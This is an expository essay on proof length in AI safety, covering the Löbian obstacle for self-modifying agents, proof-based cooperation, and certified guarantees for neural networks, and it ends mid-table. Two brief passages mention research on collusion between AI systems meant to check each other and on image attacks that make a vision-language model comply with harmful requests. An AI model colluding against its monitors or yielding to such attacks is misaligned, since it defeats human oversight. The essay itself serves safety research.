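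*Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* (Freund, 2016) shows that the proofs need induction of about this strength. If induction is available only for formulas with one quantifier fewer, and the number of colours increases with n in a certain way, the length of the shortest proofs eventually exceeds every function that PA can prove to be defined for all inputs. A proof in PA contains finitely many induction axioms, so the number of alternating quantifiers in them has a limit. If such a proof established the general principle, it would give short proofs for every n using only induction within that limit, which is impossible.

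The general law behind these instances is that every one of them is provable in PA. PA can prove this law, because a simple program takes n and k and prints the natural proof for those values, and a weak part of PA can verify that the program always works. To conclude that all the instances are true, one also needs the principle that whatever PA proves about such matters is true, and PA cannot prove that principle. Freund suggests that a family of proofs follows an intelligible idea only if one can verify by fairly elementary means that the idea always works. This rules out families whose proofs grow too fast.

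If the number of steps in these proofs stayed below a fixed limit, Kreisel's conjecture would be false. Freund mentions that Krajíček found linear bounds on the number of steps for a version of these instances, so the known proofs are short but do not meet the conjecture's condition.

### Turning one proof into a law

Kreisel's conjecture starts from short proofs of infinitely many instances. In practice, people often have a proof of just one instance and want to know how far it generalises. In 1986, Tom Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli described a machine learning method for this called explanation-based generalisation. In one of their examples, a program explains why a particular box can safely go on top of a particular end table. The box's weight is its volume times its density, an end table weighs 5 units, and the box is lighter. The explanation does not use the box's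 colour or owner, so the program drops them and keeps the general rule that any object whose volume times density is below 5 can safely go on any end table.

Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers, in *Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements*, present a tool that generalises formal proofs in Lean. It builds on an algorithm that Olivier Pons published in 2000. Their first example is a proof that √17 is irrational:

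- Suppose √17 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor. Then a² = 17b², so 17 divides a².
- Since 17 is prime, it divides a. We can therefore write a = 17c, which gives 17c² = b².
- So 17 divides b², and therefore b. Now a and b have the common factor 17, which is a contradiction.

The tool first replaces each 17 in the proof with a separate blank. Some steps rely on 17 being prime, so the tool turns this fact into a hypothesis about a blank. Lean's type checker then compares what each step provides with what the next requires, which forces the blanks to stand for the same number. Finally, the tool replaces the blanks with a variable n, and Lean checks the resulting proof that √n is irrational for every prime n.

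The finished Lean proof, which *Introducing Proof Generalization* prints in full, uses the primality hypothesis to get three facts: a prime that divides a product divides one of the factors, a prime is not 0, and a prime does not divide 1. The proof no longer uses any other facts about 17. The new theorem is a law with primality as a side condition, so to recover the √17 case, one only has to check that 17 is prime.

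Giving each occurrence of a number its own variable can produce a stronger law. For example, √17 + 17 is irrational because √17 is irrational, 17 is rational, and the sum of an irrational and a rational number is irrational. Pons's algorithm would replace both 17s in this proof with the same variable and prove that √p + p is irrational for every prime p. The newer tool detects that the proof never uses the equality of the two numbers, and obtains the law for √p + n, where n is any natural number.

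The tool can also detect that one number depends on others. For example, if two sets have two elements each, their union has at most four. Once the 2s are replaced with m and n, the 4 no longer fits the proof. The tool compares the expressions that fail to match and replaces the 4 with m + n.

A bad choice of hypothesis can make the law useless. The usual proof that √2 is irrational relies on the fact that every odd number has the form 2r − 1. Replacing 2 with n gives a theorem that assumes every number not divisible by n has the form nr − 1. This theorem is true, but 2 is the only number above 1 that satisfies its hypothesis. Gandhi and colleagues suggest using a larger part of the proof as the hypothesis, namely that n divides a exactly when n divides a². This holds for every n that has no square factor above 1.

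The general law also depends on which proof one starts with. Another way to prove that √2 is irrational is to count how often 2 occurs as a prime factor on each side of a² = 2b². The count is even for a² and odd for 2b², so the two sides cannot be equal. This proof generalises to the square root of every whole number that is not a perfect square.

Calculations are an obstacle to generalizing a proof because they can remove the original numbers from it. If a proof shows that 2 times 3 is even by computing 6 and checking that 6 is even, the 3 may no longer appear in Lean's record of the proof, in which case the tool cannot replace it. If the proof instead uses the fact that 2 times any integer is even, the tool can replace 3 with any integer.

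Gandhi and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a question from the 1993 British Mathematical Olympiad. Let p be a prime above 3 and let m = (4^p − 1)/3. The task is to show that 2^(m−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by m. For p = 5, m is 341. Since 2^10 − 1 = 3 × 341, the number 2^10 leaves remainder 1, and since 340 = 34 × 10, so does 2^340. The same argument works for any p, with 2p in place of 10, except for one step. We checked by calculation that 10 divides 340, which gives no reason why 2p should divide m − 1. The proof therefore generalizes at most to a law that assumes 2p divides m − 1, and proving this assumption for every prime p above 3 takes a new argument.

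## How can an agent prove something about a successor it cannot predict?

A general law makes N + 1 = 1 + N easy to prove, but you could also prove it by working through the digits. An agent that has to prove its successor safe may have to rely on a general argument. Researchers in agent foundations, which studies idealised decision-making programs, consider an agent that can rewrite its own code or build a more capable successor, but only after proving that the result will be good. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes one such design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which rewrites any part of its code once it has proved that the change raises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability). Such an agent cannot check a successor's future actions one at a time, because it cannot work out what they will be. If it could, the successor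 would be no better at choosing actions than the agent itself.

Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Vingean reflection* compares the agent to the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue. They could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to believe that it would play to win because they knew how it searched through possible continuations. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, means reasoning in this way about a system whose exact outputs one can't predict. In formal work, this becomes a rule that proofs may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "every action that the successor takes".

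### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the agent and its successor both use a theory T, such as PA with some axioms about their environment. Each takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. The obvious argument for building the successor has three lines:

- The successor takes an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
- If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
- Therefore, every action that the successor takes is safe.

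The agent can prove the first line from the successor's code, and this takes no longer for a successor with a trillion possible actions than for one with ten. We can call the second line the trust principle. T cannot prove it for every b without also proving that every action is safe, even though the principle seems harmless.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. To derive this from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, suppose T proves the quoted statement, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The extended theory then proves that T does not prove φ. T fails to prove φ exactly when the extended theory is consistent, so the extended theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

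Suppose T proves the trust principle for every action. Then for any particular action, however dangerous, Löb's theorem gives a proof in T that the action is safe, so an agent using T would approve any action.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

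The obstacle applies only to the general law. If the agent has a proof in T that one particular action is safe, it can check the proof and conclude that the action is safe without using the trust principle. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with every modification. This avoids having to trust unseen proofs, but something must then check each modification before it takes effect, whereas the agent in the three-line argument wanted to approve all the successor's actions in advance.

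### Trust levels

One way around Löb's theorem is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with the added axioms "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses T₅ can prove the trust principle for a successor that uses T₄. That successor can approve one that uses T₃, and so on, but the fifth successor has only T₀ and can't approve any successor by this method. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, although the purpose was to build more capable agents.

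Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric polymorphism, which shares its name with a feature of the programming languages that Wadler studied, replaces the numbered levels with a parameter. There is a single theory T with a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number, and for each formula φ it has the axiom

if T proves φ(κ), and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1)

These axioms are safe to add. If κ is 0, they are true because their condition "κ > 0" is false. Now suppose all theorems of T are true when κ is n. If T proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, which is what the axiom requires when κ is n + 1. By induction, every theorem of T is true for every value of κ.

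The agent now acts only on a proof that nothing will go wrong during the next κ steps. Its successor follows the same rule and takes over one step later. If κ > 0, the axiom lets the agent conclude that the successor's actions are safe for the remaining κ − 1 steps. The agent can directly check the first step, in which it builds the successor, so the proof covers all κ steps. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. Both agents use the same theory, so every later agent can approve its own successor with the same argument.

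In exchange, the agent gives up goals without a time limit. Suppose the successor has proved that an action will never cause harm. This statement does not contain κ, so the agent can conclude only "if κ > 0, the action will never cause harm", which is weaker than what it requires. If it accepts the weaker statement, its own predecessor can conclude only "if κ > 1, …", and so on. T cannot remove these conditions. It cannot prove even that κ > 0, because all its theorems are true when κ is 0. We can reason from outside that a guarantee for κ steps holds for ten steps or a million, but the agent cannot.

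### Proofs of limited length

Another way around the obstacle is to limit the length of the successor's proofs. Using the truth definitions from the previous section, PA can prove for each n that if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ is true. But it needs a separate proof for each n. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch shows what would follow if a single proof covered every n.

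We write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Critch's theorem states that if the theory proves

for all k: if □_f(k) p(k), then p(k)

then there is a number k̂ such that the theory also proves

for all k > k̂: p(k)

How fast f has to grow depends on the length of k, which is about lg k characters in binary, and on how much longer it takes to prove that a proof exists than to write the proof itself. If φ has a proof of n characters, let E(n) be the number of characters needed to prove □ₙφ in the theory. Then f(k) must eventually exceed E(c lg k) for every positive constant c. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, in which case f(k) = k grows fast enough.

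Writing k adds to the length of the proof, just as writing the digits of N did for N + 1 = 1 + N. If a law about all k has a proof of L characters, then with abbreviations the instance for a particular k has a proof of at most 2L + lg k characters, plus a constant. For k = 10^100, writing k takes only 333 binary digits, while a limit of k characters allows a proof of 10^100 characters.

To prove the theorem, we choose a function g that grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that f outgrows E(g(k)). A standard construction for self-referring formulas then gives a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if □_g(k) ψ(k), then p(k)".

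- Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The theory can then also prove that this proof exists. Together, the two proofs give a proof of p(k), which has fewer than f(k) characters if k is large. By the premise of the theorem, p(k) is true.
- This shows that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) is true. But that is equivalent to ψ(k), so we have proved ψ(k) for all large k, in a single proof of some fixed length N.
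- Instantiating this proof for a particular k takes about 2N + lg k characters. For large k, this is less than g(k), so ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and p(k) follows.

The last step works because one proof covers every large k, and only the digits of k change. For the successor, the theorem means that if a single proof established the trust principle for every limit k, then for large enough k, dangerous actions could also be proved safe.

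### Cooperation from bounded proofs

The theorem that makes trust difficult can also make programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does, so under standard game theory a player should defect.

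Now let the players be programs that can read each other's source code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if the opponent's code has so much as an extra comment. Critch's FairBot instead searches for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the theory proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

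When FairBot plays against itself, each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and none gave a correct argument. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. The theory can prove this implication for all k from FairBot's code, and the implication is the premise of Critch's theorem with f(k) = k. So for every k above some k̂, both copies find a proof and cooperate.

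Critch extends this to pairs of different programs, as long as each provably cooperates once it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. The search limit must then also grow with the length of the opponent's code. A proof about an opponent with limit m must contain m, which can have more digits than the program's own limit allows.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalised this kind of game theory in Lean. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, they state the dependence in their theorem. They use mutual cooperation as a model of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other.

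In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) accepted that Critch's theorem may be true but doubted that it applies to real programs. PA has non-standard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary natural number. Stevens argued that k̂ might be one of these extra numbers. FairBot would then need infinitely many steps to find the proof, so in practice it would defect.

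The objection fails because of the position of k̂ in the theorem. Critch does not show merely that PA proves "there is a k̂ such that …". He shows that there is an ordinary number k̂ for which PA proves "p(k) for all k > k̂", while Stevens interprets the whole theorem, including k̂, inside a model. For any ordinary k above k̂, instantiation gives an ordinary, finite proof of p(k). (Stevens also counts lines where Critch counts characters, which leaves out the cost of writing k.)

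A practical version of his worry remains, because k̂ could be far too large for any computer. Trying every possible text is infeasible even for a k of a few hundred characters. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit k̂ for a specific proof system as an open problem. The first step would be to show that the theory itself can prove the growth-rate comparisons in Critch's argument, since their being true isn't enough. Levine's plan also requires a repaired version of the cooperation argument.

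### Expected value instead of proof

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) therefore sketches tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. In that paper, an agent tiles if it never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unchanged.

Their main theorem is about a version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. For each observation, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, judged by the beliefs it had before observing anything. One action it might consider is a self-modification that would force it to respond to a later observation in a particular way.

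- By a fairness assumption, this action is worth exactly as much as one that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, provided the agent would give the forced response anyway.
- That is worth at most as much as the best combination of a non-modifying action now and a response later.
- The agent expects to do at least as well as this best combination if its later response is whatever the maximisation yields.
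- It also expects its decision rule to yield the same response, and it is certain that it will follow the rule. So it can get the same expected utility from its best non-modifying action.

This argument still rests on a general law, which is that the agent's response to every observation is the output of its decision rule. The agent uses only this law and never works out what its later response will be. One proof covers every self-modifying action because the action is a parameter. The argument no longer uses the trust principle, but the third step replaces it with a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also assume that each modification changes only one response and cannot force further modifications.

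A simpler theorem in the same paper concerns agents that choose their responses to all observations at once, and so make no later decisions that they would have to trust. Demski similarly argues in *seeking collaborators*, his call for help with this research, that earlier results with reflective oracles don't solve the problem. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that lets a program see the output of any computation in advance, including its own, so an agent with one could predict its successor in detail.

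*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption behind the third step. It lets the agent overestimate or underestimate the value of its later choice, and shows that if the resulting shortfall is at most ε, the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. The other steps do not increase this error. If the agent learns from repeated decisions, its average error shrinks towards zero. This requires either further assumptions about how its decisions affect each other, or a commitment to keep trying every combination of actions, but less and less often. An agent that makes only one decision cannot use the second option. The agent also learns how reliably it follows its decision rule, so it no longer has to be certain from the start that it will follow it. But the agent can still make rare large errors while its average error shrinks towards zero, and a single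 bad modification could be irreversible.

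## Which guarantees hold for a neural network whatever its weights?

The simplest way to guarantee something about a neural network without studying its weights is to clamp its output. We add a final step that replaces the output y with

max(−1, min(1, y))

so that anything above 1 becomes 1 and anything below −1 becomes −1. The smaller of 1 and y is at most 1, and so is −1, so the larger of these two values is also at most 1. This proves in a few steps that the clamped output never exceeds 1.

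For a network with a trillion weights, we put the formula for its output in place of y. As with N + 1 = 1 + N, the proof copies the weights into its last lines and uses none of their digits. The only side condition is that y is a number. (Computer arithmetic also has a value called "not a number", for results such as 0 divided by 0. Some clamping functions return it unchanged, so a proof about real code has to deal with this case.)

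Clamping a network's output can keep a steering angle or a drug dose within a safe range, but it does not show that the value is right.

### Why most proofs have to use the weights

If some setting of the weights violates a property, any proof that a particular network has that property must use some fact about the network's actual weights. A proof that used no such fact would also show, by universal generalisation, that every setting of the weights has the property. That is false, so a sound theory cannot prove it.

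A proof that holds for any weights cannot establish most of the properties people care about. For example, if developers can train the same architecture either to refuse a request or to comply with it, no such proof can show that the network refuses.

Training may never produce the bad settings. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of what training produces is beginning to emerge. But they expect it to favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. A prediction that trained networks almost always have a property is good evidence that a particular one has it, but not a proof.

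A general law can still do most of the work if it leaves only a simple fact about the particular network to check.

### Adding noise to the input

An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier f into a classifier g that provably resists small changes. Given an image, g returns the class that f is most likely to return after we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel.

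Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most likely class under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

from the original. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If we know only that p_A is 0.9, we can use 0.1 for p_B, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness levels.

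The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that return A with probability p_A on the original cloud, we look for the one that returns A least often on the moved cloud. This worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with B on the side towards which the cloud moves. Its probability of returning A falls to

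Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ)

which is above one half as long as |δ| is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, so the theorem holds for any f. It is also the best possible, since no larger radius follows from the probabilities alone.

The side condition is the value of p_A, which depends on the weights and the image. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues instead run f on many noisy copies of the image and calculate a lower bound for p_A that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001. This resembles the random proof steps of Bienvenu and colleagues. A trace of the runs would prove how f classified those copies, but not that p_A is above the bound.

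Certifying a large radius also takes many runs of f. Even if f returns the same class for all n copies, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), so a radius of 4σ requires about 100,000 copies. Using that many copies for 50,000 images takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026).

In 2019, the method certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. This figure counts only images that g also classified correctly. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a design by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in which a network with 552 million weights removes noise from the image before a classifier with 305 million weights labels it. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, this design reached 64.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1. It reached 0% at 2 because, by the formula, 10,000 copies cannot certify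 a radius above about 3.2σ, which is 1.6 here. The version by Sun and colleagues chooses a noise level for each image and reached 60.6%, 48.0% and 17.0% at the same three radii. They formalised their theorems in Lean, but the side condition still depends on sampling.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. Attackers can alter an image so that such a model complies with a harmful request. They kept the text fixed, added noise to the image and had a second language model judge whether each answer was harmful. With 100 noisy copies, they could certify a radius about half as large as with 10,000. For one request, most answers under noise were harmful, so the side condition failed and they could not certify a refusal. The method covers only changes to the image, and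 they leave changes to the text as an open problem.

Each certificate also covers only one input and those close to it, so a new input needs new runs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the number of runs per image from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 determine the answer and one certifies it. In exchange, the guarantee holds only on average. The method is expected to approve an answer that an attacker has changed on at most 5% of future inputs.

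Even a full certificate does not show that the answer is correct. A classifier that returns "cat" for every image has an unlimited radius.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. Training involves random choices, so the same data can lead to many different settings of the weights. Take two sets of training data, one of which lacks a single example from the other. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible results,

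P(result in S, first data set) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, second data set) + δ

Someone who studies the weights can therefore learn little about whether a particular example was in the data, no matter how they analyse them.

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, was trained with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Each training example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or word fragments. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that a sequence was or was not in the data. If we ignore the tiny δ, studying the weights can raise their odds that it was from even to at most e² (about 7.4) to 1, a probability of about 88%.

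Each training step computes how each example in a batch would change the weights. Private training shortens any change that exceeds a fixed length, adds the changes up, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. The shortening limits the influence of any one example, whatever the weights are. VaultGemma's noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the maximum length. That is too little to hide an example within a batch, but each example, a sequence of tokens, had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. A general theorem about such procedures then gives the total ε and δ for all 100,000 steps.

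The guarantee holds only if the training run actually followed this procedure. We cannot check that from the finished weights, because a run without privacy protection could have produced the same ones. A proof would need a trace of the run, or at least trustworthy evidence that the right code ran with properly random noise.

The guarantee also treats identical sequences as separate examples, and a document could appear in VaultGemma's data up to seven times. With seven copies of a sequence, the factor e² can grow to e^14, or about 1.2 million. But when Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma on about a million excerpts from its training data, they found no memorised text, while all the Gemma models without this protection had memorised some.

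Differential privacy reduced VaultGemma's quality to roughly that of ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for a Gemma model of similar size without the guarantee. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports an average factual accuracy in texts about science of 39.5% with differential privacy and 50.4% without it. Differential privacy limits what the weights reveal about any single training example, but a model trained with it can still make false or dangerous statements.

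### Models with short descriptions

A model can do well on its training data and badly on new data, but a theorem limits the difference if the model has a short description. Suppose errors range from 0 to Δ and the n training examples are independent random draws from the same source as the new data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is now any failure probability we choose, every model satisfies

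average error on new data ≤ average training error + Δ√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where L is the length in bits of the model's description, in a code that we fixed before seeing the data.

The proof is a counting argument, like the proof that most strings are incompressible. For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that its training error is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²/Δ²). At most 2^L models have a description of L bits, so the chance that this happens to any of them is at most 2^L times that bound. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula. A suitable code extends the result to all lengths at once. The weights affect the bound only through L and the training error.

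With a million examples and errors of 0 or 1, a description of 100,000 bits adds about 0.19 to the bound on the error rate. A description of 20 million bits adds 2.6, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The tokens in a text are not independent, so researchers use a modified theorem for language models. One of the terms it adds to the training loss is about

(L ln 2 / D) × ln V

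where D is the number of training tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary. For a model with 20 training tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, each bit of description per weight adds about 0.375. At 32 bits per weight, this term alone is 12, which is worse than the loss of 10.8 from guessing all tokens with equal probability. At 4 bits it is 1.5. The previous best bounds for such models, from *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), relied on rounding the weights to 4 bits.

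*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) reduced the description to about 1 bit per weight, even for models with a billion weights. The method uses two models, a student and a teacher. The student generates possible training texts, and the teacher, which learns from real data, chooses which ones the student trains on. The description records only these choices, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree. Anyone who has the choices, the student's initial weights and the random seed can repeat the training and obtain the same student. The number of bits per weight falls as models grow, so the bounds get tighter. If a trillion-weight student also needed only 1 bit per weight, the Kolmogorov complexity of its weights would be at most about a trillion bits, compared with the 16 trillion bits needed to store them at 16 bits each.

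The resulting bound applies to the student, not the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out more generally that a bound for a compressed model may not hold for the original. The side condition also takes a lot of computation to check, because decoding the description means repeating the student's training. Qiu and colleagues calculate the description's length without writing it out, because finding the selections can take time exponential in the disagreement between the two models.

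Finally, the bound covers only average performance, so a model that behaves dangerously on one input in a billion can satisfy almost the same bound as one that never does.

### How many weights a proof has to read

A proof that uses facts about only some of a network's weights proves the property for every setting of the others. So if changing one weight alone could violate the property, the proof must use at least one fact about that weight. In an ordinary network, a large enough change to almost any weight can alter the output for some input, so a proof about all inputs usually has to use facts about nearly all the weights. These facts can be simple, such as "no weight in this layer exceeds 0.1", but checking them still means reading every weight in the layer.

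Reading a random sample of the weights can be enough if we accept a weaker conclusion. In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Czumaj and Sohler (2025) study simple networks whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1. They give a test for whether such a network always outputs 0, and the number of weights it reads does not depend on the network's size. The test accepts with probability at least 2/3 if the network always outputs 0, and rejects with at least that probability if the network is far from doing so. "Far" means that one would have to change more than a certain fraction of the weights to make the network output 0 on nearly all inputs.

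This test may accept a network that outputs 1 because of a few unusual weights or only on rare inputs, and those are often the cases that matter for safety. Deciding exactly whether the network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. Reading all the weights is therefore usually necessary but may be far from sufficient.

### What counts as short

Reading a trillion weights once takes little computation compared with using or training the network. A network that uses all its weights performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce a token, or about two trillion operations. One pass over the weights with similar arithmetic per weight therefore takes about as much computation as producing one token.

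Training takes vastly more computation. At 20 tokens per weight, training processes 20 trillion tokens. Qiu and colleagues count a training step on a token as three times the work of running the network on it, so training takes as much computation as 60 trillion passes. A side condition that takes a million passes would add less than a ten-millionth to that total.

A written proof is longer than the computation because it has to justify each operation. If each justification takes 1,000 characters, the proof for one pass would be two petabytes, about the size of the computer-checked proof about colouring the numbers up to 161.

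We can therefore reasonably call a proof about a network short if its length is a modest multiple of the number of weights. A proof that checks every input one by one would be far too long. VaultGemma, for example, has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, so there are about 10^5,538 possible sequences of 1,024 tokens.

### A cheap check with a useless result

One side condition that takes little more than a pass over the weights to check is a limit on how sensitive the network is to its input. A function has a Lipschitz bound of K if changing its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than K × d. If one layer has a bound of K and the next a bound of M, the two together have a bound of KM, because the second layer multiplies any change in the first layer's output by at most M. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the smallest possible bound is the matrix's spectral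 norm, the most by which it can stretch any vector. The square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries is at least as large as the spectral norm, so it is also a valid bound, and computing it takes one pass over the entries.

Suppose we have proved that each of a network's 100 layers has a norm of at most 2. The law gives a bound of 2^100, or about 10^30, for the whole network. The proof is short and correct, but the bound is too loose to be useful, because it allows the output to change by about 10^24 when the input changes by only a millionth.

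The true sensitivity can be far lower than the product of the layers' norms, because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, while the next halves the first and doubles the second. Together they leave every input unchanged. With 50 such pairs, the true sensitivity is 1, but the product of the norms is 2^100.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues encountered this problem in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), with a language model of 145 million weights. They limited the weight norms during training and combined the layers' bounds into one for the whole network. The version that predicted the next token as accurately as an ordinary model, 39.4% of the time, had a bound of 10^264, but its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. When they forced the bound below 10, accuracy fell to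 21%. The smallest valid bound would avoid this looseness, but it is computationally hard to find.

Alternatively, one can design the network so the simple calculation gives a good result. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image classifiers with one to two billion weights in which no layer increases distances. Each layer then has a bound of 1, and so does the whole network, however many layers it has. If the highest output score exceeds every other score by more than √2 × r, no change of size r to the image can alter the answer. Checking this takes one run per image, without sampling. Zargarbashi and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 41.2% for the larger network on ImageNet at a radius of r = 0.14. Randomized smoothing reached 56% at this radius with a much smaller network, but it took 2,000 runs per image and gave only a statistical guarantee.

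## How short are proofs about what one trained network does?

For small networks trained on simple tasks, researchers have found proofs that are millions of times shorter than checking every input. The shortest of these proofs prove much less than the longer ones. For a whole language model, the same approach has so far given only vacuous bounds.

The guarantees in the previous section relied on a network's design or on simple facts about its weights, such as their size. The shorter proofs here also use the algorithm a particular network has learned.

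### A law about all networks and a trace for one

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each proof combines a program C, which takes a network's weights and returns a number, with a proof Q that, for every setting of the weights, this number is at most the network's true accuracy. If C returns 0.95 for a particular network, Q and the trace of that run together prove that the network is at least 95% accurate.

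Q is the general law here, and the trace checks its side condition. Q has to be proved only once, and the length of that proof does not depend on the weights. The trace therefore makes up almost all of the full proof, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by counting the arithmetic operations in C, without writing out the traces.

C could return 0 for every network, which makes Q trivial and the bound vacuous. Or it could run the network on every input and count the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation.

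Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks answer correctly on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The network gives each of the four input numbers an attention score, which depends on that number and on the last number in the list. It turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, with each share proportional to e^score. Each input number raises or lowers the scores of the 64 possible answers in proportion to its share. The last number also has a small direct effect on the answer scores. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

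Mechanistic interpretability is the work of recovering such an algorithm from the weights. In these networks, a number gets on average about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and most numbers mainly raise their own score as an answer. The largest number therefore gets most of the attention, and the network copies it.

### From 16.8 million inputs to triples

We can avoid checking every input because each of the four numbers contributes separately. Let m be the largest number, q the last one and w a wrong answer. For an input number t, let s(t) be its attention score and d(t) the amount by which it favours w over m. Let D be the direct effect of q in favour of w. The network prefers m to w exactly when the sum of

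e^s(t) × (d(t) + D)

over the four input numbers is negative. (The shares also have a common denominator, but it is positive and doesn't affect the sign.)

For the input 50, 3, 17, 20, the sum is the average of the sums for 50, 3, 3, 20 and 50, 17, 17, 20. If both of those are negative, so is their average. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The order of the numbers also has a small effect, so the proof assumes the least favourable order.

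Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of triples grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input. If the list had 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about 10^29 times as many inputs, but the cubic proof would need only about 25 times as many operations.

To shorten the proof further, C must avoid going through every triple. If the third number is well below the largest, it gets a tiny share of the attention, so its exact value hardly matters. C can treat all such numbers as one case and assume that each does as much harm as the worst of them. There are 100 variants of these sub-cubic proofs, and the table gives average results for some of them.

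| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% |
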